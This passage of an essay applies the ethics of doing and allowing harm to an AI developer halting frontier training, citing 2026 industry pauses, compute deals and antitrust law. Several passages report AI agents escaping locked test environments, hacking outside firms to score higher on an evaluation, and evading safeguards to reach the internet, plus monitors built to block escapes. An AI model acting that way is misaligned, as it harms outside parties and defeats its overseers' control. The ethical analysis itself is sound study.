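### Halting only the training

A company that stops training but keeps selling and studying its existing models withdraws the least protection. Even under Quinn's and Bennett's tests, which count kicking away a rock as doing harm, this company only allows harm. The remaining reason for doubt was that "halting" sounds like an action.

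Frances Kamm's account of killing and letting die makes it less important whether halting counts as an action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that letting someone die has two essential features that can make it more acceptable than killing. The victim loses only life that he would have had through the agent's help at that time, and the alternative is to interfere with the agent. Some killings share these features, and Kamm considers them morally equivalent to letting die. A plain halt seems to have both features, because people lose safety that they had only through the company's current work, and keeping it would mean making the company train more models. So even someone who considers halting an action could judge the company as we judge people who decline to help.

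### Taking back a safety tool

The accounts can conflict when a company takes back something it has finished and handed over. Two hypothetical examples show that this depends on the kind of thing it takes back.

Suppose a company uses its own staff and computers to test other developers' models for dangerous abilities. If it closes this service, it stops giving help, much as it does when it halts training, and nearly every account implies that it allows whatever harm the untested models cause. But a developer that had already paid for a year of tests would have a claim to the remaining ones, and Woollard might count ending them early as doing harm.

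Now suppose the company wrote a monitoring program that several rivals installed on their own machines, where it runs without the company's help. When the company leaves, it sends an update that switches the program off. By Quinn's and Bennett's tests this is doing harm, while Foot and Rickless would call it enabling and therefore allowing. Under McMahan's rule, the company is like the worker who unsealed the pipe, because the program was already working and no longer depended on its maker. Kamm's first feature is missing too, since people lose a protection that did not depend on the company's current efforts.

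Woollard's verdict depends on who owns the program. Companies usually license software instead of selling it. If the licence lets the company withdraw the program at will, the company resembles Bob driving away his own car, and it may only be allowing the harm. McMahan no longer thinks that legal ownership settles such cases once somebody else has secure possession, as his change of mind about the stolen kidney showed. The two accounts agree about a plain halt but could therefore disagree about withdrawing a program because of a clause in its licence.

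Foot's account may also be less lenient than it looks. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard suggests that Foot should say that someone who removes a barrier belonging to the victim sustains a harmful sequence that would otherwise have stopped without that person doing anything. Removing the barrier would then count as doing harm. But the monitoring program belongs to its maker or to the developers whose systems are dangerous, not to the people in danger. The suggestion would therefore apply here only if it also covered barriers that other people maintain for the victim's sake.

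For Barry and Øverland, the answer would depend on what the program was doing. They distinguish removing a rock from a rolling cart's path from removing a rock that holds a cart still at the top of a hill. Woollard explains that they find a complete causal process in the second case, because removing the rock releases the energy stored in the cart. A program that screens a rival's models before release resembles the rock in the path, so switching it off would enable harm. A program that keeps a running AI agent out of systems it would otherwise attack is more like the rock holding the cart still, so switching it off looks like doing harm.

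A standard is harder to withdraw than a program. A notice published alongside Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* describes the Model Hardware Standard, a shared specification for AI agents that operate physical devices, which Anthropic is previewing with a first group of research laboratories and manufacturers. If Anthropic dropped the standard now, these participants would lose help they had only just begun to receive. If manufacturers later built it into their machines, Anthropic could stop improving it but could not easily remove it.

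Safety policies are similar. Anthropic could rewrite its own in 2026, but not the frameworks that it says its first policy had encouraged elsewhere. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also promises to try to match competitors' better safeguards. If it copied one, that safeguard could remain in use after the competitor left the frontier, though the promise is not evidence that any company has yet copied a safeguard in this way. A company that wanted to leave without removing protections could keep its own tools working by giving users the source code and enough notice to take over maintenance.

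### Capacity and staff that pass to a rival

When one developer gives up computing capacity, another may soon take it. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the two companies had scrapped an expansion in Abilene, Texas, after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Meta then considered leasing the site, and the chipmaker Nvidia helped with its discussions. About three weeks later, Associated Press' *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026) reported that the site's developer, Crusoe, said it would build two data centre buildings and a power plant there with Microsoft. OpenAI was not pausing, and said it had chosen to put the extra capacity elsewhere. Nothing in these reports suggests that Microsoft is less careful than OpenAI.

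Capacity has also moved towards a company that presents itself as cautious. Anthropic has announced that it will use all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports a price of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and says that either side can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX is also a competitor. Its stock-market filing, quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026), says that it was training its own model, Grok 5, at a second site, Colossus II.

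Suppose that Anthropic stopped frontier work and gave notice on its chip agreement with SpaceX, and that SpaceX then used the chips to train stronger models less carefully than Anthropic would have. Anthropic would have given SpaceX nothing, because the chips were already SpaceX's. Its monthly payments had only kept SpaceX from training on them. For McMahan and Woollard, ending the payments would be allowing harm, because the barrier was Anthropic's own money and needed more of it every month. By Quinn's and Bennett's tests, giving notice would probably count as doing harm, while letting the agreement run out in 2029 would probably count as allowing it. The same awkward difference arises between the board that cancelled its frontier work and the board that let it lapse.

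A company that sold its own chips to a careless rival would be adding to the danger, not just ceasing to hold it back. Quinn would count the sale as an action that contributed to the harm. On Woollard's account, the rival's receiving the chips, training a model on them and releasing it are all positive facts, so nothing breaks the chain. McMahan's allowance for people who withdraw their own help does not apply, because selling chips to a rival is not a way of ceasing to help the public. If the rival would otherwise have stalled, Foot would say that the company sustained the harmful sequence, which she describes as initiating "a new stage of the sequence". Her account is less clear about a sale that only let the rival work faster.

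The company might reply that the rival would have bought chips from somebody else. Howard-Snyder's case of Sassan shows why this does not turn the sale into allowing harm. Sassan, an assassin, shoots a man while a second assassin waits, ready to fire if Sassan hesitates. The victim would have died anyway, but Sassan plainly killed him. The absence test gives the wrong answer here, and Woollard traces the mistake to the assumption that people who do harm must make the difference to whether it occurs. A consequentialist could still say that the sale mattered little if other sellers were ready.

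A company also has some choice about who gets its computing capacity. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". In Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, he says he was willing to lease Colossus 1 after meeting Anthropic's team, because "no one set off my evil detector" and training had already moved to the second site. A cautious developer could vet its buyers in the same way, or keep the chips to serve its existing customers. Anthropic had been rationing customers' access before the deal, and a company in that position could immediately use computers freed from training.

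Unlike chips, staff do not belong to the company. If researchers resign after a halt and join a less careful rival, the company has only stopped giving them frontier work. Preventing that move would mean interfering with people who are free to leave. A company that transferred a whole team to the rival as part of a sale would come much closer to supplying the rival.

### Publishing the weights

A company might publish its model weights when it leaves frontier work, perhaps so that outside researchers can study the model or so that its rivals are not the only ones with such systems. Anyone with enough computing power could then run the model without the company's monitoring, and the company could not recall the copies. This might be serious for models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons. For these, Anthropic's policy recommends that a developer make a strong argument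 that neither use of its products nor "theft of model weights" will make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Publishing the weights would give anyone the same access as stealing them.

McMahan's rule about removing barriers does not excuse the company here, because the rule concerns protection against a danger that comes from elsewhere, and this danger comes from the company's own model. Applied mechanically, the rule would imply that the company merely allowed harm, since the security that had kept the model from careless people was the company's own and needed constant effort. But a keeper who opens his own lion's cage is not excused by having built the cage and paid for the lock. In Foot's terms, the company would be starting a new sequence of events for anyone who previously had no way of getting such a model.

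The harm from publishing a model would depend on what people could already get. Rivals a few months behind would gain little, while people far from the frontier might gain a great deal. Publishing a model that had fallen behind those already available for download would add little danger.

### Halting only while in the lead

If a company pauses only while it leads, there may be no harm to classify as done or allowed. A firefighter who takes in his own net while nobody is on the roof has neither killed anyone nor let anyone die. Anthropic has promised a pause of this kind, to last as long as it is clearly ahead.

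The company's lead shrinks during the halt. If it resumes before anyone overtakes it, it will have less time to spare when the next danger appears, and a catastrophe might follow that a longer lead would have prevented. By the reasoning that applies to a plain halt, the company would have allowed that catastrophe. But a company that halts to make its systems safer is using its lead for one of the purposes that justified having it, and a lead it would never use this way would protect people much less.

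The company also has to know how far along its rivals are. If a less careful developer has secretly moved ahead, the company is already in the same position as one that halted and let a rival take over, although it may be less to blame because it did not know. It could also overestimate its rivals and resume too early.

A company that halts must also be able to start again. If it gave up its computing capacity or lost its best researchers during the halt, a temporary stop might become permanent. Someone who defends a halt because it will end before any rival gets through the barrier therefore has a reason to favor paying for chips that the company isn't using for training.

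## Whether a cautious developer's work holds rivals back

All of the verdicts so far assume that a cautious developer at the frontier is holding back a harm. If it isn't, a company that stops removes no protection, and there is no withdrawal to classify. Nobody can observe how rivals would have behaved without the company, so the evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from companies with an interest in the answer.

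Whether stopping would remove a barrier depends on how a future in which Anthropic carries on compares with one in which it stops. Amodei instead compares the present world with one in which Anthropic never existed, and people often confuse the two comparisons. Their answers could differ. Anthropic may have made the world less safe by entering the race and making every company hurry, yet its departure today might still leave the field to worse companies. Or it may have made AI safer mainly through techniques and laws that would outlast a pause, in which case it has done a great deal of good but stopping would take little of that away.

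Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's record over six years supports its strategy, but he was mostly defending his decision to found the company and run it as he has. A good record is some reason to expect good influence in future, but it does not show how much of that influence would end if the company stopped.

For a cautious developer to act as a barrier, its caution must also affect the outcome. Some people who want Anthropic to pause doubt that it does. They argue that if AI is easy to control, whichever company leads will manage it, since even a reckless company doesn't want to lose control of its own systems. If control is extremely hard, a careful company will fail too. On this view, a careful leader would protect people only if the difficulty lay somewhere in between.

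Amodei thinks developers' choices can make the risks of AI very small, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with fixed odds of disaster. Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this because Anthropic's strategy cannot be justified otherwise. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he does not think good practice and moderate caution are enough for superintelligence.

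Some leaders might fail to solve even an easy problem. A company can want to keep control of its systems and still be careless about it. It may also do less to prevent customers from misusing its models, since other people would suffer most of the harm.

### Who would take the lead

If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably lead at first, rather than the least careful developer in the world, because Anthropic's American competitors are closer behind it than the Chinese companies are. Anthropic's claim therefore depends a good deal on whether OpenAI and Google are less careful than it is.

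Some evidence suggests that OpenAI is reckless. In July 2026 it disclosed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into outside companies. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that there had been similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Axios lists several people who had recently left OpenAI, among them its head of safety systems and its head of ethics. But it also notes that OpenAI's August pause partly reversed the usual roles of OpenAI and Anthropic.

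Employees' opinions differ more clearly between companies. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a count by Andrew Trask, who divided each company's signatures by its number of employees on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. Mowshowitz thought SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, was conspicuously missing. The figures measure what staff were willing to sign, which is only loosely related to how a company trains its models.

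A company's confidence that it is more careful than its rivals is weak evidence that it is. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that every leading developer might believe this about itself, and each would then conclude that it should keep going. At least some of them would be wrong. Outside evaluators could compare the companies' caution more reliably if they had similar access to every company. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic has begun to give such access to organisations including METR and SecureBio.

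### Evidence that rivals copy caution

Amodei's main evidence is that rivals adopt a responsible practice after recruits tell them it was the reason they chose Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this dynamic but sees a weakness in it. People who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they may name a safety practice they don't much care about, which gives the company they turned down a false idea of what recruits want. That could still make a rival more careful, but the effect might not last once the rival noticed that the practice made little difference to hiring.

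OpenAI's August pause is some independent evidence that employees can influence how cautious a company is. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without the pause. If he is right, the threat of resignations gave OpenAI a reason to slow down. That threat is presumably stronger when researchers can move to another leading company they consider safer, and a cautious developer that left the frontier would attract them less.

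The companies' safety methods have also become more alike, though not necessarily because rivals copied Anthropic. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that after the summer's incidents OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its safety teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. Anthropic built a similar system, which blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test environment. OpenAI described its system first, and it also brought in METR to investigate its incident before Anthropic announced that it would do the same. Both companies were responding to similar failures, so they could have arrived at similar remedies independently.

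Claude Mythos is the strongest evidence for Anthropic's influence. In April 2026 the company revealed that this model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, and it gave only selected partners access. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the Trump administration into an unprecedented role as the industry's gatekeeper. People who favour a pause add that the head of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency responded by calling for a German AI safety institute.

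OpenAI later showed similar restraint. In August it slowed the release of Astra and told the US government in advance, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September it had decided to restrict access to the model's strongest capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

Anthropic may well have made it easier for OpenAI to do this, by showing that a company could hold back a model and by getting the government involved. But OpenAI also had its own reasons, since Astra looked dangerous and the company had just had a serious incident. Governments may also have reacted more to what Mythos could do than to Anthropic's decision to restrict it.

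Mythos supports one part of the case for frontier work, because a company with only older models would have had nothing so alarming to withhold. But the influence came from withholding the model, so Mythos also supports the view that a longer pause, by a company still near the frontier, would make governments and rivals pay attention.

### Evidence that the work speeds rivals up

Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues more forcefully that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence, it induces other companies to race too. OpenAI's leaders treat a similar effect as a benefit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that from a commercial perspective "competition drives progress". If so, a strong company that left the frontier would probably reduce the pressure on the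 others. But OpenAI and Google would still be competing with each other, and with Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese companies, so the effect might be small.

Rivals can also learn from a leading company's models through distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. If the accusation is true, American companies' frontier work has been helping some of the developers they say they must stay ahead of. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argues in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal.

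That argument is about American companies slowing down together. If Anthropic stopped alone, a Chinese developer could distill OpenAI's or Google's models instead, and could still use the models Anthropic continued to sell. The developer would lose the most where Anthropic's models were clearly the best. Companies can also restrict distillation without halting their training, and Willison reports that Anthropic has called for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations".

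The small gap between the leading companies is harder to interpret. It might mean that a leader can't hold the others back for long, or that the others learn from it quickly. It also suggests that no single company is essential to the pace of progress. If so, a company that stopped alone would not slow the field much or put people in much greater danger. Favaro and Clark made a similar point in June, writing that a pause by one laboratory would accomplish little.

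A lead of a few months may matter more than it used to, however. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to Ortutay. At twice the speed, a three-month lead covers as much progress as a six-month lead did before. METR estimated Anthropic's own pace, not how much Anthropic speeds up other developers. But the estimate suggests that a company using its best models to build better ones could pull away from its rivals, or quickly fall behind if it stopped while they kept going.

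The evidence that Anthropic restrains rivals is mostly about how they test, monitor and release their models, while the evidence that it speeds them up is about how soon those models become powerful. Anthropic could be making its rivals more careful while also leaving them less time to take precautions. The public evidence is too thin to show which effect is larger, let alone how each would change if the company stopped.

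### The pauses of 2026

Two leading companies halted part of their training in the summer of 2026, which might seem to offer a direct test. OpenAI acted after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at least one other firm to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to make its research systems more secure and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would use about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

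OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during the pause. Some work stayed on hold for longer than two weeks, including the largest reinforcement learning run it had planned. OpenAI's *path to astra* again describes the pause as covering only "certain frontier training".

Anthropic paused some work after three incidents that it disclosed in July, in which its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios, it stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments on unreleased models for several weeks and halted outside tests of those models' hacking abilities. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. By the start of September most of the reinforcement learning had resumed, though some high-risk environments were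 still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

Both pauses followed incidents that the companies disclosed in July, so OpenAI and its closest rival, Anthropic, were probably holding back some of their training at the same time, although the public did not yet know about Anthropic's pause. Anthropic disclosed it about two weeks after insisting that it did not need one. OpenAI then went ahead with Astra, which it had launched by 11 September.

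We can learn little from this about what happens when a company stops alone. A rival several months behind could not have overtaken either company in a few weeks, and neither company could gain much on the other while both were slowing down. Each halted the training that worried it most and continued with other frontier work. It is also hard to know what Google, Meta or the Chinese developers did in those weeks, because the accounts of the pauses come mostly from the two companies that paused.

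The pauses also do not show that caution spreads from one company to another, because both companies had just had a serious incident and so had a reason to pause whatever the other did. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter appeared at about the same time, and Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited it with the pauses. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit that works on AI standards, told her that the changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of the companies' ad hoc decisions to slow down.

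OpenAI held back training again in September, delaying work on its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

Anthropic's six-week delay, announced on 30 November, should be a better test because it was public from the start and did not follow a particular incident. More than 100 technical staff who had been pushing the frontier moved to projects such as alignment (Rojas 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that would make later models more capable. Johnson reads the delay partly as an attempt to nudge other companies into calling for a larger halt.

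Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day, which Lotz reports proposed shared safety standards and limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become. Anthropic will not resume before January, so it is too early to say whether anybody will copy its delay, and six weeks may again be too short to show what a rival would do without competition from Anthropic.

### Whether a pause would spread

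If one company's pause led others to pause, it would strengthen people's protection. Early work on AI races gave little reason to expect others to follow. Amanda Askell and colleagues described the pressure to cut corners on safety as a collective action problem with the same structure as the prisoner's dilemma. Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called on all laboratories to halt large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no laboratory paused.

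Companies have since shown that they will sometimes slow down without an agreement, at least for a few weeks. They can become frightened of their own systems, their researchers can threaten to leave, and a short delay may do them less harm than they feared. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the six-week delay. The company had been publicly traded for less than two weeks and investors may have had other reasons to buy, but they evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. The early view still seems right about long pauses, since nobody has yet tried one.

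Some people who want Anthropic to stop think that a longer pause would spread too. They imagine the company halting work on more capable models for three months, putting all its resources into safety and letting outsiders check that it had stopped. It would explain why it considered the danger serious and ask other companies to join. Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, have both suggested that they would stop if others did, so they would be under great pressure to join. Governments would see that a leading company was willing to lose money over the danger. Less cooperative developers, such as Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese companies, would probably not catch up much in that time.

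Critics answer that a company can make the gesture of pausing only once. If others carried on, it would have lost its lead, as well as the customers, staff and access to governments that might have helped it win a global agreement later. Its safety research might also suffer, because it could no longer pay for enough computing power. Some would delay a pause until more researchers at rival companies were worried.

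Another objection is that rivals and governments need evidence that would alarm them too. When Anthropic restricted Mythos, people could understand the danger because the model had found real security flaws. If Anthropic stopped work because its safety techniques were "not adequate", without showing why, outsiders might see arrogance or marketing. Some critics think a pause could work if Anthropic first tried everything it could to fix the problem, then had outside evaluators check its evidence and present it to the other companies.

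The events of 2026 fit this objection fairly well. Specific, public failures came before the summer pauses, whereas a general appeal in 2023 led to no pause. But the 2023 appeal came from outsiders, and none of these events involved a leading company stopping for months at great sacrifice, so such an example might still be more persuasive.

The remarks by Altman and Hassabis may also mean less than they seem to. Anthropic made its statement of this kind on the assumption that the other leading developers would verifiably pause too. If its rivals mean something similar, one company's pause would not be enough, because each of them would still be waiting for the rest. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that at a September staff meeting, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival laboratories. A company that paused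 first might get such talks started sooner, but it would have less to offer in them because it would already have made the concession the others wanted.

### The law on agreeing to stop

US competition law might prevent companies from agreeing to stop together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without considering the reasons for them. Felstead explains that a promise among competitors to limit what they produce is a standard example, and that an agreement to stop developing and releasing AI models looks much like one.

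A court might not accept safety as a defence even if it did weigh the benefits. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to worse engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction. A company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

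The legal risk depends on how companies arrange the pause. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed a scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous abilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. Felstead sees little legal concern if each company decides for itself, under public pressure, whether to pause. A formal agreement is much riskier. He thinks that separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still reduce what its competitors could sell. Features such as commitments, notification, checks and penalties for cheating make a pause reliable, but they would also help to prove an illegal agreement.

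Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. In November he called for legislation that could block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety improved to match. Felstead argues that such a law would largely remove the problem, because companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. He also suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could issue guidance on safety cooperation, which would be quicker but less certain.

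For now, a US company that wants its rivals to stop can lawfully stop first and publish its reasons, but it takes a serious legal risk if it first asks them to promise to stop too. Favaro and Clark wanted a collective, verified pause, which is the kind the law makes hardest to arrange.

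## Whether the rivals' own choices shift the responsibility

In most of the standard cases of withdrawing a barrier, a fall, an illness or hunger threatens the victim. Once an enemy has taken away a jumper's net, the jumper falls without anyone else making a choice. If a cautious developer held its rivals back and then stopped, a catastrophe would still depend on what people at those rivals decided to do. They would have to train the system, rush or skip the tests, and release it, and they could refuse at every step. Many people would say that the catastrophe was the rivals' doing, whatever the cautious developer had done.

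### A free act between the halt and the harm

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known form in *Causation in the Law* (1959). *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the Cambridge Law Journal, quotes one version of their principle. If a second person's "free, deliberate, and informed" act exploits a situation that a first person created, and the two are not working together, the act normally relieves the first person of criminal responsibility. Lawyers say the act breaks the chain of causation. An encyclopedia entry also titled *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a police officer who comes to investigate a burglary and steals the householder's wallet. The wallet would not have been stolen without the burglary, but a court would probably not hold the burglar responsible for its loss.

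The principle matters outside the courts too. According to Lipton (1992), in *Causation Outside the Law*, Hart and Honoré thought the law follows distinctions people already make in ordinary judgments about causes. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support for the principle in recent experimental psychology. But that evidence concerns which events people pick out as causes, and people may be wrong to excuse the first person. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* compares a man who shoots his victim with one who brings about the death through someone else's free choice, and argues that this difference does not in itself make the second man less to blame.

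The principle is about who caused a harm, but people can also be at fault for failing to prevent one. If a man knows a murder is about to happen and could stop it by phoning the police, the murderer's free choice does not excuse him for not phoning. So a company that stopped could not defend itself just by saying that its rivals caused the catastrophe. The rivals' choices might still reduce how much the company had to sacrifice to hold them back. Barry and Øverland's ranking of costs also suggests this. Woollard explains that the ranking depends partly on how much control people have over whether their actions lead to harm, and a company does not control its rivals.

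### When the first person saw it coming

A second person's choice does not always break the chain of causation. An attacker usually remains responsible when the victim gets hurt trying to escape, unless the victim's reaction was so foolish that no one could have foreseen it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that, in general, the more predictable someone's behaviour is, the less likely it is to break the chain, even if it is fully voluntary.

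This is awkward for a company that believes less careful rivals would take over if it stopped. That prediction is its main argument for continuing, but if it stopped anyway, the same prediction would show that it had foreseen the danger. Anthropic has published the prediction in its safety policy.

However, Feinberg also asked how strong a push the first person had given. *Novus Actus and Beyond* applies this question to an English case in which a woman poured acid over her former lover to disfigure him. After many months of constant pain, and once doctors had ruled out any improvement, he requested and received euthanasia in Belgium, where it was lawful. The trial judge thought the woman had no murder charge to answer. The Court of Appeal left the question to a jury, which convicted her only of causing grievous bodily harm with intent. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that the death was the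 woman's doing as well as the man's choice, because he had clung to life until his injuries left him without hope.

A pause would give rivals hardly any reason to be careless. They are already trying to build stronger systems, and their own ambitions would explain most of their carelessness. The *Causation in the Law* entry suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to act than when they merely give them an opportunity. A company that pauses gives its rivals an opportunity, and if they were hurrying mainly to keep up with it, the pause also removes one of their reasons to be careless.

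Foresight also has a limited role, because it usually extends responsibility for something that was already wrong, such as an attack. In *Hughes*, a UK Supreme Court case, Hughes was driving carefully, but without a licence or insurance, when an oncoming car swerved into his path. The other driver, who was overtired and high on heroin, died. He would have survived the journey if Hughes had stayed at home, and Hughes was breaking the law by driving at all. The court nevertheless ruled that Hughes had not caused the death, because nobody could properly criticise the way he drove.

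The case is only an analogy, because the court was interpreting one particular offence, but it suggests that a company would not become responsible for a rival's catastrophe merely because it foresaw the catastrophe and could have prevented it by continuing its own work. Critics would first have to show that the company was wrong to stop. That would be easier if it had stopped in the hope that a rival's accident would frighten governments into regulating AI. Courts say that intended consequences are never too remote, and a company that intended the accident could hardly blame the rival for causing it.

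### When the second person is careless

Hart and Honoré's principle is easiest to accept when the second person deliberately uses an opening to do harm. A less careful rival does not want a catastrophe and may not think one is likely, so it is unclear whether its choice is "informed". Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, quotes a version of the principle that also covers a second person who is "recklessly courting" the harm. That would include a rival whose leaders knew they were running a serious risk and went ahead, but not clearly one whose leaders had honestly convinced themselves that their system was safe.

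This has the odd result that the better a rival understood the danger, the less responsibility the company that stopped would bear. Altman and Hassabis, who have both spoken of stopping if others did, could hardly claim to be unaware of the general danger, though they might sincerely believe their own precautions were good enough.

A later person's carelessness often does not end an earlier person's responsibility for a harm. When a wounded man dies after negligent medical treatment, courts often hold the attacker responsible for the death, and the doctor may be liable as well. One person's responsibility therefore need not reduce another's, and showing that a rival was reckless does not by itself show that the company that paused was blameless.

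Bazargan-Forward thinks that both people can be responsible, but that the second does an additional wrong. In one of his cases, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The vandal wrongs the property's owners, and he also wrongs the worker by turning the worker's mistake into a contribution to the damage, which makes the worker liable for it. The worker cannot have wronged the vandal in this way, since he gave the vandal an opportunity but did not make him take it.

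By this reasoning, a company that wrongly stopped would have its own complaint against the rivals who made its pause part of a disaster. But that complaint would not excuse the company, just as the worker might still owe the owners compensation if the vandal escaped.

The worker also did something wrong in the first place, and he left behind the means of doing the damage. A company that only halts its training leaves behind no such means. It is more like a neighbour who, unasked, checked the building site every evening and removed any keys left in the bulldozers, then one day stopped. Whether he shares the blame for a joyride depends on whether he had a duty to keep checking.

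Other people's choices also make the harm less certain. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a careless rival takes the lead after a halt, and that its lead would add ten percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe. Stopping then adds five points, half of what the rival adds by going ahead. Bazargan-Forward thinks such differences partly explain why the second person usually behaves worse than the first. But the first person's act can sometimes add more risk than a second person's, because it can open the way to several people. If a halt might let in either a very dangerous rival or a fairly safe one, it could add more risk than the fairly safe rival would by taking the lead.

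### George and the keener chemist

Bernard Williams described a man who faces much the same argument as a cautious developer in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, his 1973 book with J. J. C. Smart. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and cannot find work, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such weapons. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on if George refuses, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research along faster. He wants George to have the job partly because the other chemist's zeal alarms him.

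Williams thought utilitarians would say George should obviously take the job. As consequentialists, it makes no difference to them whether a bad outcome comes from what George does or from what he fails to stop someone else doing. Williams called this the doctrine of negative responsibility. He objected that it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

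According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006), Williams objected that utilitarianism decides whether George should take the job without making sense of the difference between a person's own agency and other people's. According to the entry, readers commonly mistake this for simply a claim that George would be wrong to take the job.

Williams explained the difference with a second example, in which a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free the other nineteen if Jim shoots one. Otherwise a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty. If Jim refuses, the deaths are in a sense an outcome of his refusal, but he does not make Pedro shoot. Williams thought it more revealing to consider how Pedro's plans affect Jim's decision. If someone must always prevent the worst outcome, whoever plans the worst act can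 end up deciding what he must do.

If a cautious developer must stay at the frontier for as long as anyone there is careless, the least careful developer could determine what the cautious one does. Anthropic's policy works somewhat like this, because one careless competitor near the lead is enough to release the company from its promise to delay.

Consequentialists can reply that Pedro, not Jim, is the murderer and deserves the blame, but that Jim still has to decide whether nineteen more people will die. The relatives of the dead could truthfully tell him that he could have prevented it, and it would seem self-indulgent to let people die to avoid killing someone himself. The same could be said of a company that stopped because it did not want to build something dangerous itself.

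Williams admitted that the charge of squeamishness was powerful, but he did not think it added a new argument. It treats Jim's horror at shooting a captive as just an unpleasant feeling, when to Jim it expresses the thought that shooting would be wrong. Someone who already thinks like a utilitarian will give the feeling almost no weight, and the charge gives others no reason to start thinking that way.

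However, Williams did not think that other people's choices always excuse us. He seems to have thought that Jim should probably shoot, and he found it hard to imagine anyone in Jim's position saying that it was none of his business. A catastrophe caused by AI could be far worse than twenty deaths, so if a company knew that stopping would lead to one, that would count heavily against stopping. But a company can only forecast what its rivals will do, whereas Jim knows what Pedro will do.

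George and a cautious developer are both given the same reason to do work they think dangerous, which is that someone less scrupulous would otherwise do it. Both also stand to gain by agreeing, since George would get a salary and the developer would keep its revenue, so both have reason to be suspicious of how convincing they find the argument.

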